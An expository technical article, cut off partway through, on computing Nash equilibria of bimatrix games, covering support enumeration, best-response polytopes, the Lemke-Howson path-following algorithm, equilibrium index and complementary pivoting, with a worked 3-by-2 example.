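# Computing Nash equilibria of two-player games: Lemke-Howson, the global Newton method and the sequence form

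## Two-player games and the problem of finding an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in the early 1950s that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that the players may randomize. The proof uses fixed-point theorems. Li, Huang and colleagues note in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) that it is non-constructive, meaning that it shows an equilibrium exists but gives no way to find one.

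Some procedures find an equilibrium of a two-player game exactly, in finitely many steps. Lemke and Howson published the classical one in 1964, and it works on a game written as a table of payoffs. Other methods start from a tree of moves, the natural description of a game such as poker. All of these methods rely on a few facts about payoff tables.

### Bimatrix games and best responses

Let the row player have m pure strategies, the rows of a table, and the column player n, the columns. Both choose at the same moment. If the choices are row i and column j, the row player receives the entry in row i and column j of a matrix A, and the column player receives the same entry of a matrix B. The pair (A, B) is a bimatrix game. A small one, from von Stengel's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021), will serve as the running example. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

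| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, A = [3 3; 2 5; 0 6] and B = [3 2; 2 4; 3 0].

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written x = (x₁, …, xₘ) for the row player and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for the column player. Its support is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability. Each player wants to maximize their expected payoff. If the column player plays y, the expected payoffs of the individual rows are the entries of the vector Ay, and the expected payoff of x is the average of these entries weighted by x, which is xᵀAy. A best response to y is an x that maximizes xᵀAy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

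Taken literally, that definition asks for a comparison of x with infinitely many alternatives. The best-response condition reduces it to a finite check: x is a best response to y exactly when every pure strategy in the support of x is one. To prove it, let u be the largest entry of Ay, the payoff of the best single row. Then

xᵀAy = Σ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ = u − Σ xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ).

Neither xᵢ nor u − (Ay)ᵢ is negative, so no mixture earns more than u. A mixture earns exactly u when every term of the last sum is zero, which means (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row with xᵢ > 0. The same argument works for the column player.

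Under this condition, a player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent among the strategies in the mix, so the opponent's payoffs, rather than the player's own, determine the probabilities. The row player's probabilities must make the column player indifferent, and vice versa.

With two players, these indifference conditions are linear equations, because the payoff of each row is linear in y. With three players, the payoff of a pure strategy involves products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equations become polynomial. This is the main reason exact methods are much better developed for two players.

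### Finding equilibria by trying supports

The best-response condition suggests a direct method: guess which strategies each player uses, solve for the probabilities, and check the result.

The example has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, ((1,0,0), (1,0)). Row 1 is the best response to column 1, and column 1 is the best response to row 1. The best response to column 2 is row 3, but the best response to row 3 is column 1, so no pure equilibrium uses column 2.

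Now suppose that the row player mixes rows 1 and 2 and the column player mixes both columns. Rows 1 and 2 have the same expected payoff when 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 2y₁ + 5y₂, which gives y = (2/3, 1/3). The expected payoffs of the three rows are then 3, 3 and 2, so the row player has no reason to play row 3. The two columns have the same expected payoff when 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 2x₁ + 4x₂, which gives x = (2/3, 1/3, 0). The pair (x, y) is therefore an equilibrium.

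There is also an equilibrium in which the row player mixes rows 2 and 3. The row player is indifferent between them when 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 6y₂, so y = (1/3, 2/3). Against this y, rows 1, 2 and 3 give payoffs of 3, 4 and 4, so row 1 is not a best response. The column player is indifferent when 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 4x₂, so x = (0, 3/5, 2/5).

No equilibrium mixes only rows 1 and 3, for two separate reasons. These rows have equal payoffs only at y = (1/2, 1/2), where both give 3 but row 2 gives 3.5. Also, the column player is indifferent only if 3x₁ + 3x₃ = 2x₁, and combining this with x₁ + x₃ = 1 gives x₁ = 3/2 and x₃ = −1/2, which are not probabilities.

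The game therefore has three equilibria:

| Row player | Column player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 and 3 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 3 and 8/3 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4 and 12/5 |

The general form of this method is support enumeration. For each size k and each choice of k rows and k columns, it solves the linear equations that equalize the payoffs of the chosen rows and of the chosen columns. It then checks that no probability is negative and that no strategy outside the chosen sets has a higher payoff. The example has six pairs of supports with k = 1 and three with k = 2.

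A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy with a support of size k has more than k pure best responses. In such a game, the two strategies of any equilibrium have supports of equal size, which is why there was no need to try all three rows against two columns. At an equilibrium (x, y), every row in the support of x is a best response to y, and y has at most as many pure best responses as there are columns in its support. The support of x is therefore no larger than that of y. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that the support of y is no larger than that of x.

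Raising the column player's payoff in row 1, column 2 of the example from 2 to 3 makes the game degenerate. Row 1 is then a pure strategy with two best responses, and it forms an equilibrium with any *y* that puts at most 1/3 on column 2, so there are infinitely many equilibria. However, von Stengel points out in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999) that a game is nondegenerate with probability one if each payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, because degeneracy requires the payoffs to satisfy an equation. Tables derived from game trees are an important exception, for a reason explained below.

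### How fast the search grows

Support enumeration can be done by hand for a 3 by 2 game, but an n by n game has "2n choose n" minus one pairs of equal-sized supports, or roughly 4ⁿ/√(πn). Restricting the search to equal sizes does little to slow this growth, because there are about 4ⁿ support pairs in total.

Geometry does better. The requirement that no strategy pay more than the ones in use is a set of linear inequalities, and for each player these inequalities cut out a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. In a nondegenerate game every equilibrium strategy corresponds to a vertex, or corner, of such a polytope, so it is enough to list vertices. There are at most about 2.6ⁿ of them. The exact formulas give:

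| n | Equal-sized support pairs | Most vertices of one player's polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251 | 42 |
| 10 | 184,755 | 4,004 |
| 20 | about 138 billion | about 40 million |

Vertex enumeration is also faster than support enumeration when one player has many more strategies than the other. If one player has a fixed number d of strategies and the other has n, support enumeration takes on the order of n^d steps and vertex enumeration about n^(d/2), according to Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026). They regard vertex enumeration as the best method for finding all equilibria.

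No method for finding *all* equilibria can be fast on every game, because the list of equilibria can be too long. In the n by n game where both players get 1 if they pick the same number and 0 otherwise, it is an equilibrium for both players to mix evenly over any nonempty set of numbers, because each number in the set gives the same expected payoff and every other number gives 0. This game therefore has at least 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, which is more than a million when n is 20. Finding just one equilibrium is a more hopeful problem.

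Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. An algorithm is exponential if its number of steps multiplies with each unit added to n, as 2ⁿ and 4ⁿ do. When n goes from 20 to 40, n³ grows eightfold, while 4ⁿ grows by a factor of about a trillion. Both terms normally refer to the worst case, the slowest input of each size, so an exponential algorithm can still be quick on nearly every input it receives in practice.

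### Zero-sum games and linear programming

Zero-sum games can be solved without searching for supports. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so B = −A, and the column player aims to minimize the most that the row player can get. This means choosing a mixed strategy y and a number u, with u as small as possible, such that no entry of Ay exceeds u. The row player's strategy x does not appear in this problem. This approach fails in a general-sum game, where A and B are unrelated, because hurting the opponent is no longer the same as helping oneself. Instead, x and y depend on each other through the condition that each pure strategy is either unplayed or a best response. The equilibria of a general-sum game can also give different payoffs, whereas all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs. In the running example, the column player does best at the first equilibrium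 and the row player at the third.

The column player's problem is a linear program, which optimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Any solution that satisfies the constraints of one program bounds the values the other can achieve (weak duality). If both programs have such solutions, their optimal values are equal (strong duality). The dual of the column player's problem is the row player's problem of finding the x with the highest guaranteed payoff. The equilibria of the zero-sum game are therefore exactly the pairs of optimal solutions to the two programs, as von Stengel shows in the 1999 survey, and the common optimal value is the value of the game.

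Suppose the row player's payoffs are the matrix A of the running example and the column player's are −A. Row 1 guarantees the row player at least 3, and column 1 limits the column player's loss to 3. These bounds are equal, so neither player can guarantee a better result, and the value of the game is 3. The two strategies certify this value, and anyone can check them without knowing how they were found. Duality gives such a certificate for every linear program that has an optimal solution.

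The best-known way to solve linear programs is George Dantzig's simplex method. The points that satisfy the constraints form a polyhedron, and if a problem in standard form has an optimum, some vertex of the polyhedron is optimal. The simplex method starts at a vertex and keeps moving along an edge to a neighboring vertex with a better value until no neighbor is better. Each move is a pivot, an algebraic step that exchanges one variable for another. The Lemke-Howson algorithm also moves by pivots but chooses them by a different rule.

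The simplex method is also the standard example of an algorithm that runs much faster in practice than in the worst case. Researchers have known since 1972 that versions of it take exponentially many pivots on some inputs, yet *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) observes that it remains an essential part of all linear programming software. Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but it is much slower in practice, according to the survey *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025).

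Kalai, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), reports two results from November 2026 by the AI company OpenAI. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the data have. The other is a proof that on some polytopes the shortest path along edges between two vertices is longer than any polynomial bound, so no method that only moves from vertex to vertex along edges can be polynomial in the worst case. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects this to have little practical effect, since real simplex codes perturb the constraints and use other tricks that the vertex-to-vertex model does not include.

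For a two-player game given as a payoff table, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently if the game is zero-sum, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for general-sum games.

### Games written as trees

Many games are described by a tree rather than a table. In such an extensive-form game, play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where the players receive their payoffs. Some nodes are chance nodes, where the branch is drawn at random with known probabilities. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the same moves must be available at all of them. A player has perfect recall if they never forget their own earlier moves or anything they once knew.

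In a small game tree from von Stengel's 1999 survey, the row player first chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, the column player chooses l or r, and then the row player chooses S or T without seeing that choice, so the two nodes at which the row player picks S or T form one information set. The row player remembers having played L, as perfect recall requires.

A game tree can be written as a table by listing each player's pure strategies, each of which names a move at *every* information set of that player. Here the row player has four: LS, LT, RS and RT. R ends the game, so RS and RT are equivalent and can be merged into one row, R, which leaves a table with three rows and two columns. The row player's payoffs in this table are those of the running example with the rows in reverse order. The table is degenerate whatever the payoffs at the leaves, because all play that begins with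 R stops at the same leaf and the column player therefore gets the same payoff in both cells of that row.

A bigger problem is that the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Suppose a player is dealt one of 52 cards at random and then bets or passes. The player has 52 information sets with two moves at each, and so has 2⁵² pure strategies, about 4.5 quadrillion. Merging equivalent strategies does not help, because any card may turn up whatever the player does. Adding one card to the deck adds only a few branches to the tree but doubles the number of pure strategies. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason for algorithms that work directly on the tree.

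There are two separate difficulties. The first is finding the right supports. Once these are known, an equilibrium of a nondegenerate table is the solution of a few linear equations, so nearly all the computation goes into picking the supports from exponentially many candidates. The second is the exponential size of the table, which can be too large for a computer to handle even before any search begins. This happens with zero-sum trees just as much as with general-sum ones. The Lemke-Howson algorithm searches for a support by following a path of vertices instead of testing supports one by one, but it needs the table. The sequence form replaces the table with a description about as large as the tree, but in a general-sum game the search still has to be done.

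## The Lemke-Howson algorithm as a path of labels

*Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (Lemke and Howson, 1964) proves, using only algebra, that every bimatrix game has an equilibrium, and the steps of the proof also compute one. Lloyd Shapley's *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (1974) describes the same steps geometrically. Most later accounts, including von Stengel's survey, follow Shapley's version.

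In an equilibrium, each pure strategy is either unplayed or a best response. The algorithm starts at a point where no strategy is played, so this condition holds trivially. It then drops the condition for one chosen strategy and keeps it for all the others. It changes the two players' strategies in turn until the chosen strategy meets the condition again, which gives an equilibrium.

### Best-response polytopes and labels

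Let y be a strategy of the column player and u the row player's best payoff against it. No entry of Ay exceeds u. If u is positive, dividing y by u gives a vector for which no entry of Ay exceeds 1. The entries of this new vector add up to 1/u instead of 1, so it records both the strategy (in its proportions) and the payoff (in its size). The same scaling works for x and B. It produces two polytopes:

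P = {x : x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1} and Q = {y : y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1}.

Here 1 stands for a vector of ones. The scaling requires positive payoffs, but we can always make them positive by adding a constant to every entry of A or of B, which changes no best response. The two zeros in the running example cause no problem because every column of A and every row of B contains a positive number.

Each polytope has m + n inequalities, one for each pure strategy in the game. Number the rows 1 to m and the columns m + 1 to m + n. A point has a label when the inequality with that number holds as an equation. In the running example, rows have labels 1, 2 and 3, and columns 1 and 2 have labels 4 and 5:

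| Label | Inequality in P | Inequality in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 0 | 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | x₂ ≥ 0 | 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 3 | x₃ ≥ 0 | 6y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 4 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 | y₁ ≥ 0 |
| 5 | 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 | y₂ ≥ 0 |

If x has label 2, the row player does not play row 2. If y has label 2, row 2 is a best response to y. The roles of x and y are reversed for columns, so label 4 on x means that column 1 is a best response to x, and label 4 on y means that the column player does not play column 1.

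A pair (x, y) is completely labeled if each label appears on x or on y. The pair (0, 0) is completely labeled, since x = 0 has all the row labels and y = 0 has all the column labels. It is called the artificial equilibrium because zero vectors cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, so they are not strategies. Every other completely labeled pair becomes an equilibrium when x and y are each rescaled to add up to 1.

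In a completely labeled pair, if one vector is zero, so is the other. If x = 0, then Bᵀx = 0, so x has no column labels. Then y must have them all, which means y = 0. The same argument works with the players exchanged. So in any completely labeled pair other than (0, 0), both vectors are nonzero and can be scaled to probabilities. If xᵢ is positive, then x lacks label i, so y must have it, and row i is a best response to y. The same holds for the columns, so the scaled pair is an equilibrium by the best-response condition. Conversely, dividing each strategy in an equilibrium by the *opponent's* payoff gives a completely labeled pair, as *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) also sets out.

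In a nondegenerate game, no point of P has more than m labels. If the support of x has size k, then x has m − k labels for unplayed rows and at most k for best responses. The points with exactly m labels are the vertices of P, and m − 1 shared labels define an edge. In Q, vertices have n labels and edges n − 1. The example has these vertices:

| Vertex of P | Strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 1, 2, 3 |
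| (1/3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 1/4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (1/4, 1/8, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| (0, 1/4, 1/6) | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 |

| Vertex of Q | Strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 4, 5 |
| (1/3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 5 |
| (0, 1/6) | (0, 1) | 3, 4 |
| (2/9, 1/9) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 |
| (1/12, 1/6) | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 |

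We can find equilibria from these tables by pairing vertices that together have all five labels. The vertex with labels 2, 3 and 4 pairs with the vertex with labels 1 and 5, which gives the pure equilibrium. The vertex with labels 1, 3 and 5 has no partner, because no vertex of Q has labels 2 and 4. Of the 30 possible pairs of vertices, four are completely labeled: the artificial equilibrium and the three equilibria found earlier by trying supports.

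### A path in the running example

The algorithm avoids listing the vertices. It starts at (0, 0) and drops one label, called the missing label. Suppose this is label 2. The table below shows each nonzero x and y as a strategy, scaled so that its entries add up to 1.

| Step | Label dropped | Move | Label picked up | Labels of x | Labels of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | x = (0, 0, 0), y = (0, 0) | | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
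| 1 | 2, from x | x to (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 5, from y | y to (0, 1) | 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, from x | x to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, from y | y to (1/3, 2/3) | 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |

Dropping label 2 from x means letting x₂ rise above zero while x₁ and x₃ stay at zero, which moves x along an edge of P. The move ends at x₂ = 1/4, where the inequality for label 5, 4x₂ ≤ 1, becomes tight. The inequality for label 4, 2x₂ ≤ 1, would become tight only at x₂ = 1/2. In the game, the row player now plays row 2, and column 2 is the best response.

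Both x and y now have label 5. Only one of these labels is needed, so the algorithm drops the one on y, which has been there since the start. The column player begins to play column 2, and y₂ rises until 6y₂ = 1. Row 3 is the best response to column 2, so y picks up label 3.

Label 3 is now the duplicate, so the algorithm drops it from x, and the row player starts mixing row 3 into row 2. Column 2 must remain a best response because x keeps label 5. The mixing continues until column 1 is also a best response, at x = (0, 3/5, 2/5), where x picks up label 4.

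The pair is not yet an equilibrium, because the row player plays row 2 with probability 3/5 although its payoff against column 2 is only 5, while row 3 gives 6. In the last move, the algorithm drops label 4 from y, so the column player shifts weight to column 1, which is now also a best response. This lowers the payoff of row 3 until, at y = (1/3, 2/3), rows 2 and 3 both give 4 and y picks up label 2. All labels are now present, and the result is the third equilibrium in the earlier list.

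If a step picks up the missing label, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the label just picked up is now on both vectors, and the next step drops it from the vector that did not just move. When the missing label belongs to a column, the procedure is the same except that y moves first. Each step is a pivot on the tableau given in the next section.

### Why the path must end at an equilibrium

The rule works because it leaves no choice after the first step. We fix the missing label and consider all pairs of vertices of P and Q that have every other label.

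Each vertex of P has m labels and each vertex of Q has n, so a pair has m + n labels, counting repetitions. A completely labeled pair has no repetitions, so the only move that keeps all the other labels is to drop the missing label from the vector that has it. If the pair lacks the missing label, it has only m + n − 1 different labels, so exactly one label occurs twice. There are then exactly two moves, because the duplicate label can be dropped from either x or y. The path arrives by one of these moves and leaves by the other. Because both polytopes are bounded, every move along an edge ends at another vertex.

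The path never visits a pair twice. To see why, consider the first pair it would revisit. If that pair lies in the middle of the path, the path has already used both of its moves, one to arrive and one to leave, so a return would require a third. If the pair is (0, 0), a return would require a second move, but only one exists. Since there are finitely many pairs, the path must stop, and it can stop only at a completely labeled pair other than (0, 0), which is an equilibrium.

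Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, compare this to fleeing through a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. Someone who enters by the only entrance and never turns back cannot revisit a room, because that would require a third door, so they must end up in a room with a single door.

The same argument shows that every nondegenerate bimatrix game has an odd number of equilibria. For a fixed missing label, the pairs and the moves between them form separate paths and closed loops. Every path has two ends, and the ends are exactly the completely labeled pairs, so the number of these pairs is even. One of them is artificial, and the others are the equilibria. The running example has three equilibria. For a degenerate game, the algorithm needs an additional rule to break ties. It still finds an equilibrium, but the number of equilibria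 can be even or infinite.

Lemke and Howson observe that their proof is valid over any ordered field, meaning any number system with the usual arithmetic and order. Fractions form such a system, so a game whose payoffs are fractions has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions, which a computer can write down exactly. The proof does not use Nash's fixed-point argument, but the two are closely related. In *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*, von Schemde shows that the existence of equilibria in nondegenerate bimatrix games is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point.

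The argument bounds the number of steps only by the number of vertex pairs, since no pair can occur twice. On some games the algorithm takes exponentially many steps, as a later section explains, although Lemke and Howson called their scheme efficient.

### The index and the direction of a path

Each completely labeled pair has an index of +1 or −1, which one can compute from that pair alone. Shapley also noticed that a path always joins a pair of index −1 to one of index +1.

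For an equilibrium, the index comes from the payoffs alone. Make all payoffs positive, and delete the rows and columns that the players do not use. In a nondegenerate game this leaves two square matrices, A′ and B′, of size k by k, where k is the size of the supports. The index is the sign of

(−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · det A′ · det B′.

Von Schemde gives this formula with the opposite sign to Shapley's original. With this choice, pure equilibria have index +1, as does any equilibrium that is the only one in its game. In the running example, where the zeros again do no harm, the results are:

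| Equilibrium | k | det A′ | det B′ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Rows 1 and 2, both columns | 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 2 | 12 | −12 | +1 |

The artificial equilibrium has index −1 by convention. The path above runs from this equilibrium to the one on rows 2 and 3, so the two ends of the path have opposite signs.

To see why this always happens, we can combine x and y into one vector with d = m + n entries. This vector lies in the product of P and Q, a polytope of dimension d in which each label has two facets (flat sides). Every facet has a normal, a vector at right angles to it that points out of the polytope. At a completely labeled vertex, d facets meet, one for each label, so their normals form the columns of a square matrix in the order of their labels. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix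 Games* (2024) defines the index as the sign of the determinant of this matrix times (−1)ᵈ⁺¹, a factor that gives the artificial equilibrium its index of −1.

Suppose again that label 2 is missing. The path first leaves the facet whose normal is in column 2 and follows an edge that lies in all the other facets, so the other columns are orthogonal to the edge. At the far end it meets a new facet, whose normal replaces the old one in column 2. The old normal points backward along the edge and the new one points forward. The other columns stay the same, so the determinant changes sign.

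If the new facet has label 2, the path ends and the columns are in the right order. The determinant then has the opposite sign from the start of the step. If the new facet has another label, say 5, there are now two normals for label 5, the old one in column 5 and the new one in column 2. The path continues by leaving the old facet, so we swap the two columns to bring the old normal into column 2. The swap changes the sign of the determinant again, which restores the sign from the start of the step. Every step therefore begins with the same sign and reverses it on arrival. Only the last step has no swap to undo the reversal, so the two ends of the path have opposite indices.

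This gives each path a direction. At a vertex in the middle of a path, there are two possible moves, one for each facet with the duplicate label. Putting the normal of one facet or the other in the column of the missing label gives determinants of opposite sign, so exactly one of the moves has the sign with which a path leaves (0, 0). That move leads toward the end with index +1. Someone who knows only the current vertex and the missing label can therefore tell forward from backward. The complexity class PPAD, discussed in a later section, consists of problems with directed paths of this kind.

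Every path has one endpoint of index −1 and one of index +1, so half of the completely labeled pairs have each index. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, so the actual equilibria include exactly one more of index +1 than of index −1.

Von Schemde proved Josef Hofbauer's conjecture that an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has index +1 exactly when one can add strategies to the game that make it the only equilibrium. One direction is easy. Unused strategies do not enter A′ or B′, so adding them does not change the index, and the only equilibrium of a game must have index +1. An equilibrium of index −1 can therefore never become the only one. The hard direction is to show that suitable strategies exist for every equilibrium of index +1.

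### Equilibria that no first label reaches

The missing label is a free choice, and different choices can lead to different equilibria. In the running example, the five possibilities turn out as follows:

| Missing label | Equilibrium reached from (0, 0) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 4 |
| 3 | Row 1, column 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Row 1, column 1 | 2 |
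| 5 | Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 4 |

With label 1 missing, the path reaches the pure equilibrium in two steps. Any pure equilibrium of a nondegenerate game can be reached in a similar way. Suppose that row i and column j are best responses to each other. If label i is missing, the first step moves x to row i and picks up the label of column j. The second step moves y to column j and picks up label i, which ends the path. The path is longer if the game has no pure equilibrium. In a 2 by 2 example by Herings and Peeters, the path goes from row 1 to column 2, which is the best response to row 1. Row 1 is not a best response to column 2, so the path takes two more steps to reach the game's only equilibrium, in which both players mix.

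No label in the table leads to the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, because that equilibrium has index −1 and a path from (0, 0) always ends at an equilibrium of index +1. Any nondegenerate game with more than one equilibrium has at least one of index −1, which the algorithm cannot reach from (0, 0) with any first label. Aggarwal (1973), in *On the generation of all equilibrium points for bimatrix games*, found that the method does not generate every equilibrium, and von Stengel lists similar observations by Bastian and Todd later in the 1970s.

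A partial remedy is to start again from an equilibrium instead of from (0, 0). *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson* (Varga, 2012) describes this for the game-theory software Gambit. If two labels lead from (0, 0) to different equilibria, then starting at the first equilibrium with the second label missing must lead to a third. In the running example, label 1 leads to the pure equilibrium and label 2 to the one on rows 2 and 3. The path that starts at the pure equilibrium with label 2 missing cannot end at (0, 0) or at the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, because the path for label 2 already joins those two. It ends after two steps at the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2.

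Restarting the algorithm from an equilibrium it has found can let it reach many more. In the n by n game where both players get 1 for picking the same number, each first label leads from (0, 0) in two steps to the pure equilibrium in which both players pick that label's number. Starting only from (0, 0), the algorithm therefore finds just n of the 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. A restart with the label of number i adds i to the set of numbers that both players mix over, or removes it if it is already in the set, so repeated restarts can reach every equilibrium.

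In other games, restarts do not help. Shapley's note contains a 3 by 3 example due to Robert Wilson, for which Theobald (2007), in *Enumerating the Nash Equilibria of Rank 1-Games*, gives the payoffs:

A = [0 3 0; 2 2 0; 3 0 1] and B = [0 2 3; 3 2 0; 0 0 1].

The game is symmetric, meaning that B is A with rows and columns exchanged. It has three equilibria, and in each of them both players use the same strategy:

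| Strategy of both players | Payoff to each | Index |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1 | +1 |

Starting from (0, 0), label 3 leads to the pure equilibrium in two steps, label 1 in three and label 2 in five. The column labels behave the same way by symmetry, so all six labels lead to the pure equilibrium. Restarting there with any label leads back to (0, 0). For every label, the path from one mixed equilibrium must therefore end at the other. The algorithm cannot reach either of them from (0, 0) or the pure equilibrium, even though one has index +1 and the other gives both players twice the payoff of the equilibrium that the algorithm finds.

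One might expect better behavior from games that are close to zero-sum. The rank of a bimatrix game is the rank of the matrix A + B. In a zero-sum game, A + B is zero and so is the rank. In a game of rank 1, every row of A + B is a multiple of a single row, which makes this the smallest step away from zero-sum games in terms of rank. A nondegenerate zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so the algorithm cannot miss any. Theobald shows that this advantage is already lost at rank 1, using the game

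A = [−28 −18; −8 −23] and B = [10 30; 20 15].

Here A + B = [−18 12; 12 −8], and its second row is −2/3 times its first. The game has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium, in which each player uses the strategy (1/5, 4/5). Once a constant is added to make A positive, the paths for all four labels lead from (0, 0) to a pure equilibrium. None can lead to the mixed equilibrium, because it has index −1. Label 1 joins (0, 0) to one pure equilibrium, so it must join the other to the mixed one, which a single restart therefore reaches.

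Islands like the one in Wilson's game already occur in games of rank 2. Adding a constant to one column of A leaves the row player's best responses unchanged, and Theobald uses this to lower the rank of Wilson's game from 3 to 2 without changing its equilibria. Theobald left open whether such an island can exist in a game of rank 1.

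## Pivoting and Lemke's method for linear complementarity problems

A person can follow a path of labels in a table of vertices. The algorithm is supposed to work without such a table, so a computer follows the path by rearranging linear equations. The same technique solves a much larger class of problems, for which Lemke's method of 1965 is the general procedure.

### The running example as a tableau

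Give each inequality in Ay ≤ 1 and Bᵀx ≤ 1 a slack variable, the amount by which its left side falls short of 1. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the slacks for the rows and s₁ and s₂ those for the columns:

| Slacks of the rows | Slacks of the columns |
|---|---|
| r₁ = 1 − 3y₁ − 3y₂ | s₁ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ |
| r₂ = 1 − 2y₁ − 5y₂ | s₂ = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂ |
| r₃ = 1 − 6y₂ | |

All ten variables must stay nonnegative. A strategy is a best response when its slack is zero, so having a label now means that a variable is zero. For example, x has label 2 if x₂ = 0, and y has label 2 if r₂ = 0. The two variables for the same label, such as x₂ and r₂ or y₁ and s₁, are complements. In an equilibrium, at least one variable of each complementary pair is zero.

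The variables on the left are basic, and those on the right are nonbasic and equal zero. The starting point is the artificial equilibrium, where x and y are zero and every slack is 1. A pivot brings one nonbasic variable into the basis and takes one basic variable out.

Let label 2 be missing again, so that x₂ enters first. As x₂ rises, s₁ would reach zero at x₂ = 1/2 and s₂ at x₂ = 1/4. Since s₂ gets there first, it leaves. Solving its equation for x₂ and substituting the result into the equation for s₁ gives

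x₂ = 1/4 − x₁/2 − s₂/4 and s₁ = 1/2 − 2x₁ − 3x₃ + s₂/2.

The next variable to enter is y₂, the complement of s₂. Now r₁, r₂ and r₃ would reach zero at y₂ = 1/3, 1/5 and 1/6, so r₃ leaves, and the equations for the rows become

y₂ = 1/6 − r₃/6, r₁ = 1/2 − 3y₁ + r₃/2 and r₂ = 1/6 − 2y₁ + 5r₃/6.

These two pivots show both rules of complementary pivoting. After the first step, the entering variable is always the complement of the variable that just left. The minimum ratio test determines the leaving variable. Among the equations where the entering variable has a negative coefficient, the one with the smallest ratio of the constant to the absolute value of that coefficient gives the variable that leaves. The algorithm stops when a variable with the missing label leaves.

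| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ | s₁: 1/2, s₂: 1/4 | s₂ |
| 2 | y₂ | r₁: 1/3, r₂: 1/5, r₃: 1/6 | r₃ |
| 3 | x₃ | s₁: 1/6 | s₁ |
| 4 | y₁ | r₁: 1/6, r₂: 1/12 | r₂ |

The last variable to leave, r₂, has label 2. The constants in the final equations give x₂ = 1/4, x₃ = 1/6, y₁ = 1/12 and y₂ = 1/6, which are coordinates of the vertices found geometrically before. The simplex method uses the same ratio test and differs only in how it chooses the entering variable.

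The two groups of equations share no variables, so each pivot changes only one group. For an m by n game, each group has about mn coefficients, and a pivot takes about mn multiplications and as many subtractions. In a 100 by 100 game, that is roughly 10,000 of each, which a computer does almost instantly. A pivot is slow only if the table is huge, but the total running time also depends on the number of pivots.

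### Ties and the lexicographic rule

In a degenerate game, two variables can reach zero at the same time. This happens in the degenerate version of the running example, where the column player gets 3 instead of 2 in row 1, column 2. The second slack is then s₂ = 1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂. If label 1 is missing, x₁ enters first, and both s₁ and s₂ reach zero at x₁ = 1/3.

When two basic variables reach zero at the same time, only one can leave the basis. The other stays in the basis with value zero, and a later pivot may then exchange variables without moving the point. The argument that a path never returns assumed that each vertex has only one basis. With ties, a vertex can have several bases, and some choices of leaving variable may make the method cycle through them forever.

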